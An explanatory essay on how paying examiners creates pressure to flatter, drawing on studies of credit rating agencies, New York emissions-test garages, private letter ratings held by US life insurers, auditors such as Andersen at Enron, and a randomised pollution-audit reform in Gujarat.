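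Markets for mortgage products had few issuers. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample of subprime mortgage securities in which 12 arrangers, the banks that put the deals together, accounted for 80 per cent of the business. Frenkel argues that this can explain why ratings were inflated for mortgage products in particular. In such a market, concern for reputation gives a rating agency reasons both to flatter and to be accurate, and an agency that cares a lot about its future may flatter more because of it.

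There is some sign that rating agencies favour regular clients among ordinary companies too. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms. They did not default any less often, which suggests the agency had not simply learned that they were safer than they looked. The advantage was also larger among firms with more incentive to press the agency for a better rating or to manipulate the information they gave it. Investors weren't entirely fooled, as they demanded a discount on these firms' bonds, which would have cancelled some of the benefit.

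### A test with 28 million cars

It is hard to test whether competition causes flattery in bond ratings, because nobody knows for certain what rating a bond deserved. Vehicle emissions checks are a simpler case. In New York State, private garages test cars for faults that might cause pollution. The owner pays for the test and wants a pass, while everybody who breathes the exhaust shares the harm. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing more cars. A satisfied owner may also come back for repairs, which can cost over $2,000 a year.

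In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Garages with more competitors were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

Of all cars tested, 93 per cent passed. For each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, a garage's pass rate was 0.089 percentage points higher. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, that is equivalent to about one failure in 80 becoming a pass. The pass rate kept rising until a garage had five or six competitors nearby, and the first seemed to make the most difference.

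Garages in busy areas might see cleaner cars, so Bennett and colleagues compared cars of the same make and model, and adjusted for age, mileage, neighbourhood and the year of the test. The association with competition was 0.072 points before these adjustments and 0.089 after them. Owners in busy areas might still look after their cars better in ways the records don't capture, so the researchers also looked at where the association was strong and where it disappeared.

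A mechanic can help a car pass dishonestly by erasing the fault codes stored in its computer just before the test. The computer then has to repeat a set of self-checks, which takes a lot of driving, and a car with too many unfinished checks fails. The rules allow two unfinished checks for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one for later cars, so this trick works better on the older ones.

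| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra garage nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Model years 1996 to 2000 (easier to manipulate) | +0.25 |
| Model years 2001 and later (harder to manipulate) | About 0 |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | Not clearly different from 0 |

Competition went with higher pass rates only for cars that were easier to manipulate. Better upkeep in busy areas should have raised pass rates for newer cars too, though perhaps by less, since older cars probably vary more in condition. Luxury cars showed no clear effect either, and their owners were less likely to switch garages when others were nearby. The study also covered 442 garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and electricity companies. These garages have no customers to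 lose, and their pass rates didn't rise with the number of garages around them.

Differences between cars seem unlikely to explain all this. They would have to appear near other garages, but only among older, ordinary cars at garages open to the public. Bennett and colleagues still don't consider their results definitive proof of cause and effect, because garages choose where to open and may choose places that differ in other ways.

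New garages have a strong motive to be lenient. They have few regular customers, can't offer a low introductory price, and often fail, with 40 per cent leaving the market within a year. Their pass rates rose about four times as steeply with competition as those of established garages. Bennett and colleagues conclude that new garages lead a "race to the bottom", but their estimates support this only where garages have many competitors nearby. With no competitors nearby, a new garage's pass rate was about 1 percentage point lower than an established one's. By these estimates, new garages became the more lenient group only when they had at least five competitors within two blocks, and the average garage had 1.6.

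Bennett and colleagues estimate that about 39,000 more cars would have failed over the four years if every garage had been more than 0.2 miles from its nearest competitor. They suggest that the extra pollution could equal that of another million cars. The million-car figure seems too high, because they assume that each wrongly passed car was among the dirtiest 1 per cent on the road, whereas about 7 per cent of all cars failed the test.

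Unlike a rating agency, a garage has no investors to convince. A pass from any licensed garage lets the owner keep driving, even if everyone nearby knows that the garage passes every car. The garage needs a reputation for leniency among drivers, and only the state can restrain it. In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits. Using these and customer complaints, it revoked 66 garages' licences and suspended 109. The study is therefore good evidence that competition can encourage leniency when the customer wants it, but it can't show how well investors' distrust restrains a rating agency.

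### When competition does not sustain misconduct

Adding competitors doesn't always increase misconduct. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) models firms that set prices, win customers and then privately decide how much to cheat. Customers bear the harm in the main model, but the paper also applies the model to money laundering, which benefits the customer and harms society.

Each firm's owner weighs the profit from cheating against the burden on her conscience and the risk of a fine that takes a share of the firm's profits. If a new rival takes some of her customers, all three shrink in proportion, so she has no reason to cheat more or less. Her decision changes only if her profit per customer changes. When the rival forces prices down, she has less profit to lose to a fine, so she cheats more.

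In some markets, however, firms respond to a new rival by raising their prices and keeping only the customers who value them most. Credit card companies, for example, charge interest well above their own costs even though hundreds of banks compete to issue cards. When a firm keeps fewer customers at higher prices, a fine costs its owner more per customer, so she cheats less.

Conscience may also make the very idea of some misconduct repellent, whether it involves ten customers or ten thousand. Thanassoulis treats this revulsion as a fixed cost. A small firm in a crowded market has too few customers for the gains from cheating to outweigh that cost, so it doesn't cheat.

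| How the owner reacts to the misconduct | Effect of new rivals on profit per customer | Few firms | Many firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs up the harm | Falls | Clean | Misconduct |
| Weighs up the harm | Rises | Misconduct | Clean |
| Feels revulsion | Falls | Clean | Clean |
| Feels revulsion | Rises | Misconduct | Clean |

When owners feel revulsion and the number of firms is moderate, the same market can settle into either honesty or misconduct. Thanassoulis cites studies of industrial pollution and of manipulated company earnings that found the most misconduct at moderate levels of competition.

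Thanassoulis conjectures that money laundering provokes revulsion, while financiers weigh up whether to sell people unsuitable products. Flattery probably belongs with unsuitable sales. An adviser can shift a judgement slightly and tell himself it is still defensible, and few people feel revulsion at rating a bond one notch too high. If so, competition should encourage flattery mainly where competition squeezes profits. Thanassoulis counts the New York garages as support for his predictions, but the state fixes the price of a test there, so competition could squeeze their profits only through other work such as repairs.

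His model also contains a safeguard that depends on customers bearing the harm. Firms stay honest if the share of customers who expect cheating, multiplied by the amount customers lose for each dollar a firm gains by cheating, is at least 2. For example, if customers lose $4 for every $1 the firm gains, half of them need to be wary. Wary customers distrust a low price because they expect the firm to recover the discount by cheating them, so cutting prices wins less business. When the harm falls on outsiders, customers have no such reason to be wary of a cheap and lenient firm.

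Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro found a similar contrast between two of their own models. In 2007 they modelled banks that advise customers on which financial products to buy, including the banks' own. The customers wanted accurate advice because they would bear the loss from a bad product. In this model, competition unambiguously reduced the banks' incentive to oversell, because banks needed to set their products apart from their rivals' and did so by giving customers honest information. This works only if customers can use the information, and many clients of financial advisers can't.

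The same garage can serve both kinds of customer. A driver who asks whether her brakes are safe wants the truth, and if she doubts a reassuring answer, she can ask another garage. California's repair regulator also describes car owners seeking second opinions on emissions tests when a car wrongly fails, but an owner whose car wrongly passes has no reason to seek one.

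## Does it matter who pays for a credit rating?

Before the 1970s, American investors paid for corporate bond ratings, mainly by subscribing to the rating agencies' publications. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment systems. If charging issuers leads agencies to flatter them, Moody's ratings should have been higher than S&P's in those years, and S&P's ratings should have risen once it began charging issuers too.

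Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher before S&P switched to charging issuers. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the two no longer differed. A stronger economy or a general loosening of standards does not explain this change, because either would have moved both agencies' ratings together and left the gap between them the same.

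The average rise was small, about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring it higher fees and for bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade than companies already at the top of the scale.

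*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same two switches and offers a more favorable explanation. An agency hired by an issuer may learn more because the issuer can show it unpublished material, such as next year's budget. After the switches, the issuer-paid agencies' predictions of default became more accurate and timely relative to those of the investor-paid agencies. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits later, so at least some of the optimism was justified. Differences between the two kinds of rating were also associated with narrower gaps between dealers' buying and selling prices, which usually means that traders are less afraid of dealing with someone better informed.

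Everyone in this dispute agrees that S&P's ratings rose, but they disagree about whether the higher ratings were deserved. The pattern across bonds doesn't settle this, because unpublished information probably also matters most for weaker companies. But more information shouldn't by itself push ratings up, since some of what a company shows an agency ought to be bad news. It would raise ratings on average only if companies shared good news more readily than bad, or if S&P had previously marked companies down for what it couldn't see, and either is possible.

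Ratings can also become too generous even as they become more informative, just as an examiner who adds five marks to every paper still ranks the candidates correctly. The best test for flattery is therefore whether some bonds default more often than others with the same rating. Defaults were rare among American bond issuers in the 1970s, so those years provide little evidence of this kind.

### Extra payments in India

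A 2010 change in Indian law made better evidence available by requiring rating agencies to disclose what each issuer paid them for services other than ratings, such as advice on managing risk. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used these disclosures to compare the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year, where one agency also sold the company consulting and another did not.

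The agency with the consulting contract rated the company 0.3 notches higher on average, where a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from BBB- to BBB. The more the company paid for consulting, the higher its rating tended to be. The effect was especially large around important thresholds such as BBB-, the lowest rating at which Indian mutual funds may buy a company's debt.

Baghai and Becker then found that an agency's consulting clients defaulted more often over the following year than other companies with the same rating, and the difference grew with the amount the clients had paid. Better information about the clients can't easily explain their better ratings, because they should then have defaulted about as often as the others.

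Companies may have given their consulting work to the agency that already rated them most generously, in which case the money didn't cause the high rating. But an agency that wins contracts this way still learns that generous ratings bring in business. The agencies ran their consulting through separate subsidiaries, which evidently didn't solve the problem. Baghai and Becker think their estimate may be too low, because the disclosure rule could already have discouraged the worst cases.

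The results from India may not hold elsewhere. Baghai and Becker mention an American study by Butler and Cornaggia that found no clear link between rating fees and ratings, though its sample was too small to rule one out. The Indian study is good evidence that issuers' money influences ratings, but all the agencies in it worked mainly for issuers, so it can't show whether investors' money would do less damage.

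### Agencies that investors pay

A few agencies still charge investors, so researchers can compare their ratings with those of the large issuer-paid agencies. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with Rapid Ratings, whose subscribers pay for its ratings. Moody's changed its ratings less but was slower to recognise that a company might default. Moody's deliberately avoids frequent changes, but its ratings still lagged after Cornaggia and Cornaggia allowed for this. Rapid Ratings also did better at ranking companies from safest to riskiest.

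However, *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, by Qin and Zhou, compared another investor-paid agency, Egan-Jones, with three issuer-paid ones and found no consistent advantage for investor payment. Issuer-paid S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch, also issuer-paid, was less strict than Egan-Jones and similarly or less accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer sudden cuts of several notches, but it also reversed itself more often.

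Each of these comparisons involves only one investor-paid agency, which differs from its larger rivals in many ways besides who pays. Rapid Ratings may have better methods than Moody's, and S&P may have better methods than Egan-Jones. S&P's switch in 1974 is stronger evidence about the effect of who pays, because the agency is the same before and after the change.

Investors don't always want accurate ratings either. Someone considering buying a bond does, but someone who already owns it would like a high rating, and a short seller, who profits when the price falls, would like a low one. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, Tang, Peytcheva and Li describe an experiment in which graduate business students acted as rating analysts. All of them received the output of a standard rating model. Those who learned that an important client had bet on the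 company's success gave higher ratings than those who learned that the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating.

Students in a classroom may be easier to sway than professional analysts, who have a career to protect, though professionals also have real clients to lose. The conditions for this kind of bias have arisen in practice. In 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for false statements in its registration documents, including a claim that it didn't know whether its subscribers had bet for or against particular securities. Sean Egan, the firm's founder and main analyst, had received such information at least three times. The SEC's complaint doesn't show that he changed any rating.

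### Why investors stopped paying

Investor payment declined mainly because investors could use ratings without paying for them, which is called free-riding. Suppose it costs an agency $50,000 to study a bond, and 1,000 investors would each gain $200 from knowing the result. The rating is worth $200,000 to them in total, and if each investor paid $100 for it, the agency would make a $50,000 profit.

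But a rating is only a few letters long, and a subscriber can easily pass it on. If 600 of the investors get it from a friend or a photocopied page, the agency collects $40,000 and loses money. Raising the price would give the remaining 400 more reason to look for a free copy. The investors may end up with no rating, even though each of them is acting sensibly.

An issuer benefits when more investors see its rating, even if they see a copy. Charging issuers therefore funds the research and lets the public read the rating for free, which particularly helps small investors who could not afford a subscription. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that issuer payment gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, despite the conflict of interest. It points out that lower-rated mortgage products defaulted more often over ten years than higher-rated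 ones, even in the 2008 crisis. This is evidence that the agencies ranked the products correctly, but they could still have rated every product too high.

Private letter ratings also prevent free-riding, because so few people see them, and they have become common among American life insurers.

### A rating that the insurer wants to be high

A life insurer collects premiums now and promises payments that may fall due decades later. In the meantime it invests mostly in bonds. Regulators require it to hold capital, which is its own money that can absorb losses before policyholders suffer, and to hold more for riskier bonds. American states regulate insurers, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) coordinates their rules. For most bonds, the capital requirement depends on a rating agency's grade, and a private letter rating counts as much as a public one.

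A flattering grade can be worth a lot to the investor who reads it. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* gives the example of a $100 million bond rated BBB, for which an insurer would set aside about $1.5 million. The insurer would need more than twice as much if the bond were rated BB+, which is two notches lower and just below investment grade, the range that investors usually regard as fairly safe. With the higher grade, the insurer can pay the difference out to its owners or use it to expand.

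A reform in 2021 was meant to stop insurers from buying the riskiest bonds within each broad rating category, but it also increased the reward for a generous rating, because small differences in ratings now affect how much capital an insurer must hold. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the old rules, an AAA bond and an A- bond both required capital of 0.39 per cent of their value, so an insurer gained nothing by getting an A- bond re-rated as AAA. The new charges are 0.16 per cent for AAA and 1.02 per cent for A-, so the same upgrade on a $100 million bond now frees $860,000.

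The insurer still loses money if the bond defaults, but it may fully understand the risk. It can hire its own analysts, demand a higher interest rate, and use the favourable rating only to satisfy the regulator. If its capital runs out, the remaining loss falls on policyholders and on the state guaranty funds that protect them up to certain limits.

It is less clear who pays for private letters. *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Drexler and Polacek (2026), describes them as ratings that only the paying investor sees. The SEC's broader definition, quoted in Callahan's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), covers ratings that an agency sends to an issuer or a limited number of third parties. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a major provider, lists "issuers, insurers, guarantors and/or underwriters of debt securities" in a disclaimer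 about its income attached to a research note by Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026). Here "insurers" probably means firms that insure bonds against default, not life insurers that buy them. KBRA describes the recipient of a private rating only as "the engaging entity".

The insurer probably commissions the rating in some cases, and the borrower or the firm arranging the loan does in others. Who commissions it matters much less than it would if they wanted different things, because a high rating suits them all. It helps the borrower sell its debt and lets the insurer hold that debt with less capital. The arranging firm and the insurer may even belong to the same group, since several investment firms that arrange private loans also own life insurers.

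### What the insurers' filings show

Life insurers' holdings of securities with private letter ratings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5 to 12 per cent of their bond portfolios. According to Callahan, the SEC found that small and medium-sized agencies, including Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, issue more than 80 per cent of the private ratings that insurers use.

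Insurers must report their bonds to regulators and identify those with private ratings, so researchers can check how those bonds performed. Two separate teams published such studies in May 2026. Gschossmann and her colleagues, of Imperial College London and Indiana University, wrote one. Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School wrote the other, *Rating Without Market Discipline*.

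The Columbia researchers looked at impairments, the write-downs an insurer makes when it expects a lasting loss on a bond. The Royal Gazette reports that they found privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated assets with the same grade, though both loss rates were below 1 per cent. By comparing these rates with the usual differences between public grades, they estimated that private ratings were two to three notches too high.

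They also found that agencies downgraded privately rated bonds less often, even though these bonds did worse. Institutional Investor reports that when a bond moved from a grade by the NAIC's own staff to a private rating, its grade went up more than four times as often as it went down. But insurers may seek a private rating mainly when they think the NAIC has been too harsh, and they may sometimes be right.

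Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds that the same company had issued in the same quarter. The privately rated bonds carried capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower than comparable publicly rated ones. Bonds from one company can still differ in risk, and privately rated bonds more often have collateral, which would justify a better grade. But among bonds with the same grade, the privately rated ones paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest, and investors wouldn't normally get that much extra for holding a safer bond.

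The team then tested whether the 2021 reform encouraged insurers to buy these bonds. Insurers whose existing portfolios faced larger increases in capital charges moved further into privately rated bonds after the reform, especially if they were short of capital. The reform seemed to make the more exposed insurers' portfolios safer, but about half the improvement disappeared once the researchers corrected for inflated private ratings.

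Drexler and Polacek ran a similar test to find out why insurers use private letters. Insurers that lost more from the new capital rules took up the letters more than those that lost less. Insurers say the letters keep sensitive information confidential. That may be part of the reason, but if it were the main one, both groups should have used the letters about equally.

### How much of the gap is flattery?

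In Drexler and Polacek's data, privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. That is roughly the difference between an A- and a BBB- bond, which are three notches apart. Some of the extra interest must compensate investors for holding bonds that are harder to sell, because large sales by insurers depressed the price of privately rated bonds much more than that of publicly rated ones. A credit rating is only supposed to measure the risk of default, so this part of the gap is not evidence of inflated ratings.

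Drexler and Polacek therefore also counted defaults, which they defined as any bond that an insurer reported in the lowest regulatory category.

| Bonds bought by life insurers, 2020–2024 | Private rating: default rate per year | Public rating: default rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 0.43% | 0.09% |
| Below investment grade | 0.80% | 0.87% |

After adjustment for other features of the bonds, private ratings came out about one notch too high on average and three notches too high among the safer bonds. These estimates are uncertain because only 64 privately rated issues defaulted, so a few more or fewer defaults could change them noticeably.

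Bond prices were a better guide to default risk than the ratings. Among bonds paying similar interest, those with private ratings were hardly any more likely to default than the others, so buyers seem to have recognised the extra risk and demanded higher interest for it, whatever the rating. Drexler and Polacek conclude that the rating inflation is mainly a problem for regulators. In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model of issuer-paid ratings, an inflated rating is worth paying for only if enough investors believe it. But a private rating can be valuable even if no investor believes it, as long as it counts under the capital rules.

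The rating agencies reject much of this. KBRA and Morningstar told reporters that they use the same standards for private and public ratings, and Morningstar called the Columbia study's conclusions "severely flawed". In the most detailed reply, Cox and colleagues, writing for KBRA, argue that an impairment is an accounting decision, not a default, and that the Columbia researchers counted a one-dollar write-down the same as a write-down of millions. The researchers also inferred the gap in notches rather than observing it, and their data didn't show which agency had rated which bond.

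These are fair criticisms, and the lack of agency names is important because if one agency produced most of the inflation, the others could be entirely honest. But Drexler and Polacek still found a gap when they counted defaults, which avoids the complaint about impairments. KBRA's *Private and Public Ratings* also reports that its private and public ratings are similarly stable. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an agency that never corrected its mistakes would also have perfectly stable ratings.

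Cox and colleagues add that the Columbia study's strongest evidence concerns bonds below investment grade, which make up only about a tenth of privately rated holdings. Drexler and Polacek, however, found a large gap among investment-grade bonds and none among riskier ones. Their finding counts against KBRA's suggestion that any problem is confined to a small part of the market. Because researchers using largely the same filings disagree about where the inflation is, it would be unwise to rely on any exact number of notches.

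Researchers also disagree about how much the inflation matters. The Columbia researchers estimated that honest private ratings would require insurers to hold about $4.5 billion more capital. Cox and colleagues put the figure at about $4 billion and point out that this is only 0.5 per cent of the capital life insurers already have. Their figures also imply that it is nearly 5 per cent of the industry's regulatory minimum, which is far less than insurers actually hold. On either measure, the industry as a whole does not appear close to failure, but some insurers are much more exposed than others. At several insurers owned by investment firms, privately rated securities make up more than 20 per cent of the rated portfolio.

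Who pays an agency doesn't determine how strict it is. Egan-Jones was the investor-paid agency in Qin and Zhou's comparison. In 2002 its executives urged the SEC to separate ratings from consulting because of the conflict of interest. It is now heavily involved in private ratings, and Gschossmann and colleagues cite work by Bonsall and others that found its ratings biased towards optimism.

### What regulators can do about it

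The NAIC's own staff warned of the problem before academics did, in a 2024 report on 109 securities that they had graded themselves and that later received private ratings. The private ratings were on average 2.74 notches more favourable to the insurers, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. After the industry objected, the NAIC withdrew the report in May 2025, saying it needed more editorial work. It had not published a new version by June 2026.

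Even without the withdrawal, the report would have been poor evidence about private ratings in general. It covered 109 securities, and KBRA points out that insurers held 8,152 privately rated ones at the time. The 109 were also far from a random sample, since an insurer has more reason to get a private rating for a security when it dislikes the NAIC's grade. This could make the average gap much larger in the sample than across the market, though it would also be a sign that insurers shop for ratings.

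The SEC can do little about this, because the law forbids it to regulate the substance of ratings or rating methods. The NAIC has gradually tightened its own rules instead. Since 2022 insurers have had to give it a report explaining the reasons for each private rating. Since 2024 a bond without such a report has counted as roughly CCC, with a capital charge of 23.8 per cent. This makes it harder to use a rating with no analysis behind it, but a well-written report can still support a flattering rating.

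Since January 2026 regulators have also been able to challenge a rating that they don't consider a reasonable assessment of risk. NAIC (2026) minutes record that the system is now operational. Staff can compare the grade with other agencies' grades for similar bonds, or the bond's interest rate with the rates on other bonds with the same grade. The interest rate is a particularly useful check because an insurer that wants a generous rating still wants to be paid properly for the risk. Staff would have to allow for bonds that pay more only because they are hard to sell.

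The NAIC is also developing a process for testing the agencies, and it may bar those with persistent problems. Rodriguez (2026), in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*, reported in September that new checks would cover ratings, the valuation of assets and offshore reinsurance. ICLE, an American think tank, warns that overly cautious rules could keep insurers out of useful investments and raise their costs without making them safer. That is a good reason to judge ratings by how bonds perform rather than treat every private letter rating as suspect.

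Making investors pay for ratings wouldn't solve this problem, because the insurer is already the investor and often seems to be the one paying. An ordinary subscriber in 1973 who bought a bond because of an inflated rating took on too much risk and got nothing in return. A life insurer that buys a bond with the same inflated rating can hold less capital from the first day, and it may share any later loss with its policyholders. Having investors pay encourages honest ratings only when those investors would lose more from a wrong rating than they gain from a high one. Regulators can bring insurers closer to that position by overruling inflated ratings often enough that they no longer save insurers any capital.

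## Can auditors paid by the firms they audit be made to tell the truth?

Company audits resemble issuer-paid credit ratings, because the company being examined pays the examiner and other people rely on the result. Managers prepare a company's accounts and often gain when the accounts look good. An outside accounting firm, the auditor, then checks whether the accounts follow the rules and gives an opinion. American law requires every company with publicly traded shares to pay for an audit. Many would probably pay anyway, since investors and lenders offer better terms to companies whose accounts they trust.

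A company with something to hide would like an auditor whom investors trust but who won't examine its accounts too closely. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites evidence that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, which gives auditors a reason not to write one.

### Andersen and Enron

Enron, an American energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001, shortly after it cut its reported past profits by about $650 million. James Greenwood, who chaired a hearing on the collapse for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that more than 4,000 employees had lost their jobs, thousands more had lost their life savings, and $70 billion in wealth had vanished. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts.

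In February 2001 Andersen's executives discussed Enron's heavy use of financing that didn't appear on its balance sheet, and whether to drop the company as a client, but decided to keep it. CNN Money (2002) reported that, according to an internal e-mail, a primary consideration was the $100 million in fees that Enron could bring. Andersen replied that the discussion was only a standard annual review, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*. CFO magazine reported that Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, also pointed out that Enron provided less than 1 per cent of the firm's fees.

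That is a fair point about the firm as a whole, but a partner's career can depend on a single large client. David Duncan, who led Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron, wrote a letter for Enron's chairman to send to the SEC, defending Andersen's right to sell Enron consulting as well as audits. Andersen had an internal group meant to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

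In 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, as SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States* reported, but that was too late to save the firm.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act increased the penalties for fraud and made chief executives and finance chiefs responsible for their companies' accounts. It also created a board to set standards for audit firms, inspect them and punish them. Its other rules on auditors made them only partly independent.

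| | What the Act changed | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | A committee of independent directors hires the auditor | The company still pays, and can still replace the auditor |
| Length of the relationship | The partner in charge must change every five years | The audit firm can stay indefinitely |
| Other services | Auditors can't sell their audit clients many kinds of consulting | Auditors can still sell them tax services |

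Fortune's *How can we prevent another Enron or worse* (2012) reports that the draft law would have made companies change audit firms as well as partners, but that accounting firms lobbied heavily against this. A firm that will lose the client in a few years anyway has less to gain from pleasing it. But a new firm doesn't know the client's business and may miss more. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that research on compulsory rotation has produced mixed results.

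The limits on consulting affected a large source of income. By 1999, non-audit work brought the major accounting firms 66 per cent of their revenue and 70 per cent of their profits. Researchers disagree about whether high consulting fees make audits worse. An auditor that sells no consulting can still lose its audit fee.

### Bias that auditors don't notice

Heavier penalties make most sense if bad audits come from people who know they are doing wrong. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore disputed that assumption in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, a 2002 article in the Harvard Business Review. According to CFO's summary, they argued that the real danger is unconscious bias among accountants who intend to do the job properly.

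Accounting rules often leave room for judgement, for example about the value of an asset that nobody trades. An auditor who hopes to keep a client may find the arguments for the client's figure more convincing and look harder for faults in the arguments against it. The auditor also approves the figure rather than proposing it, and people accept a self-serving proposal from somebody else more readily than they make one themselves.

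Moore and colleagues suggested in 2006 that this could be part of what happened at Andersen. In their account, an auditor first lets through a practice at the edge of the rules. The next year he accepts something slightly worse, because objecting would mean questioning his own earlier decision. In the third year he approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it, and by the fourth he and the client are covering up the past together.

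Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested 139 professional auditors, all recently hired from Andersen by another large firm. The auditors judged five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an investor considering buying into it. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor. The difference was modest, and the auditors' own valuations didn't differ significantly between the groups. But there was no real client to please, and the auditors had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", which probably put them on their guard.

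This experiment couldn't show whether the auditors were aware of their bias, but another in the same paper, with 112 members of the public, gives some indication. Participants played the buyer or seller of a company, or an adviser to one of them. The advisers later gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, and earned an extra $3 if it was close to an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers recognised that their role had lowered their estimates, but thought it had done so by only about $0.13 million, when they were $4.2 million below the experts. Advisers on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from their client's success, were biased too.

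If auditors are biased in this way, the threat of prison or a fine will deter them less than legislators hope. An auditor who sincerely thinks the accounts are fair won't expect the penalty to apply to her. Intent is also hard to prove. At hearings in 2000, SEC commissioners looked for an email or memo showing that an auditor had knowingly done wrong, but an auditor who has deceived herself won't have written one.

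Penalties might work better if they depended on whether the audit was wrong, whatever the auditor intended, because audit firms would then have more reason to check their staff's judgement. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues doubt that such distant and uncertain threats can outweigh the immediate rewards of pleasing a client. They would rather change the relationship, so that a company hired an auditor for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and couldn't dismiss it before the period ended. The audit firm would sell the company nothing else, its staff couldn't take jobs there, and a different firm would take over afterwards.

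They also describe a proposal by Ronen, under which companies would buy insurance against lawsuits over false accounts, and the insurer would hire the auditor. The insurer would want a strict audit because it would pay for the mistakes.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. They tested such a reform in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to send the state regulator an annual audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit in three different seasons and measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases.

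The system had several formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, so Gujarat already had the compulsory rotation that American accounting firms had resisted. But plants could still choose their next auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped an auditor, just as it helps a New York garage that tests car emissions.

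The low price of an audit suggested that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Within each region, the researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system, for a total of 233 treatment plants. The other 240 stayed under the old rules as controls. The new system made four changes.

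1. The researchers chose an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
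4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also made unannounced back-checks at some control plants near the end of the experiment, so the researchers could see how accurate auditors were under the old system.

### What the back-checks found

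At the control plants, auditors reported that 7 per cent of readings for particles in boiler smoke were over the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent were. The auditors' figures were suspiciously similar, with 73 per cent falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Auditors even failed to report that some plants were much cleaner than the law required. In many cases they seem to have made up a number within the limit, which was cheaper than measuring.

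| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' smoke readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check smoke readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but the smoke readings still bunched below the limit more than they should have.

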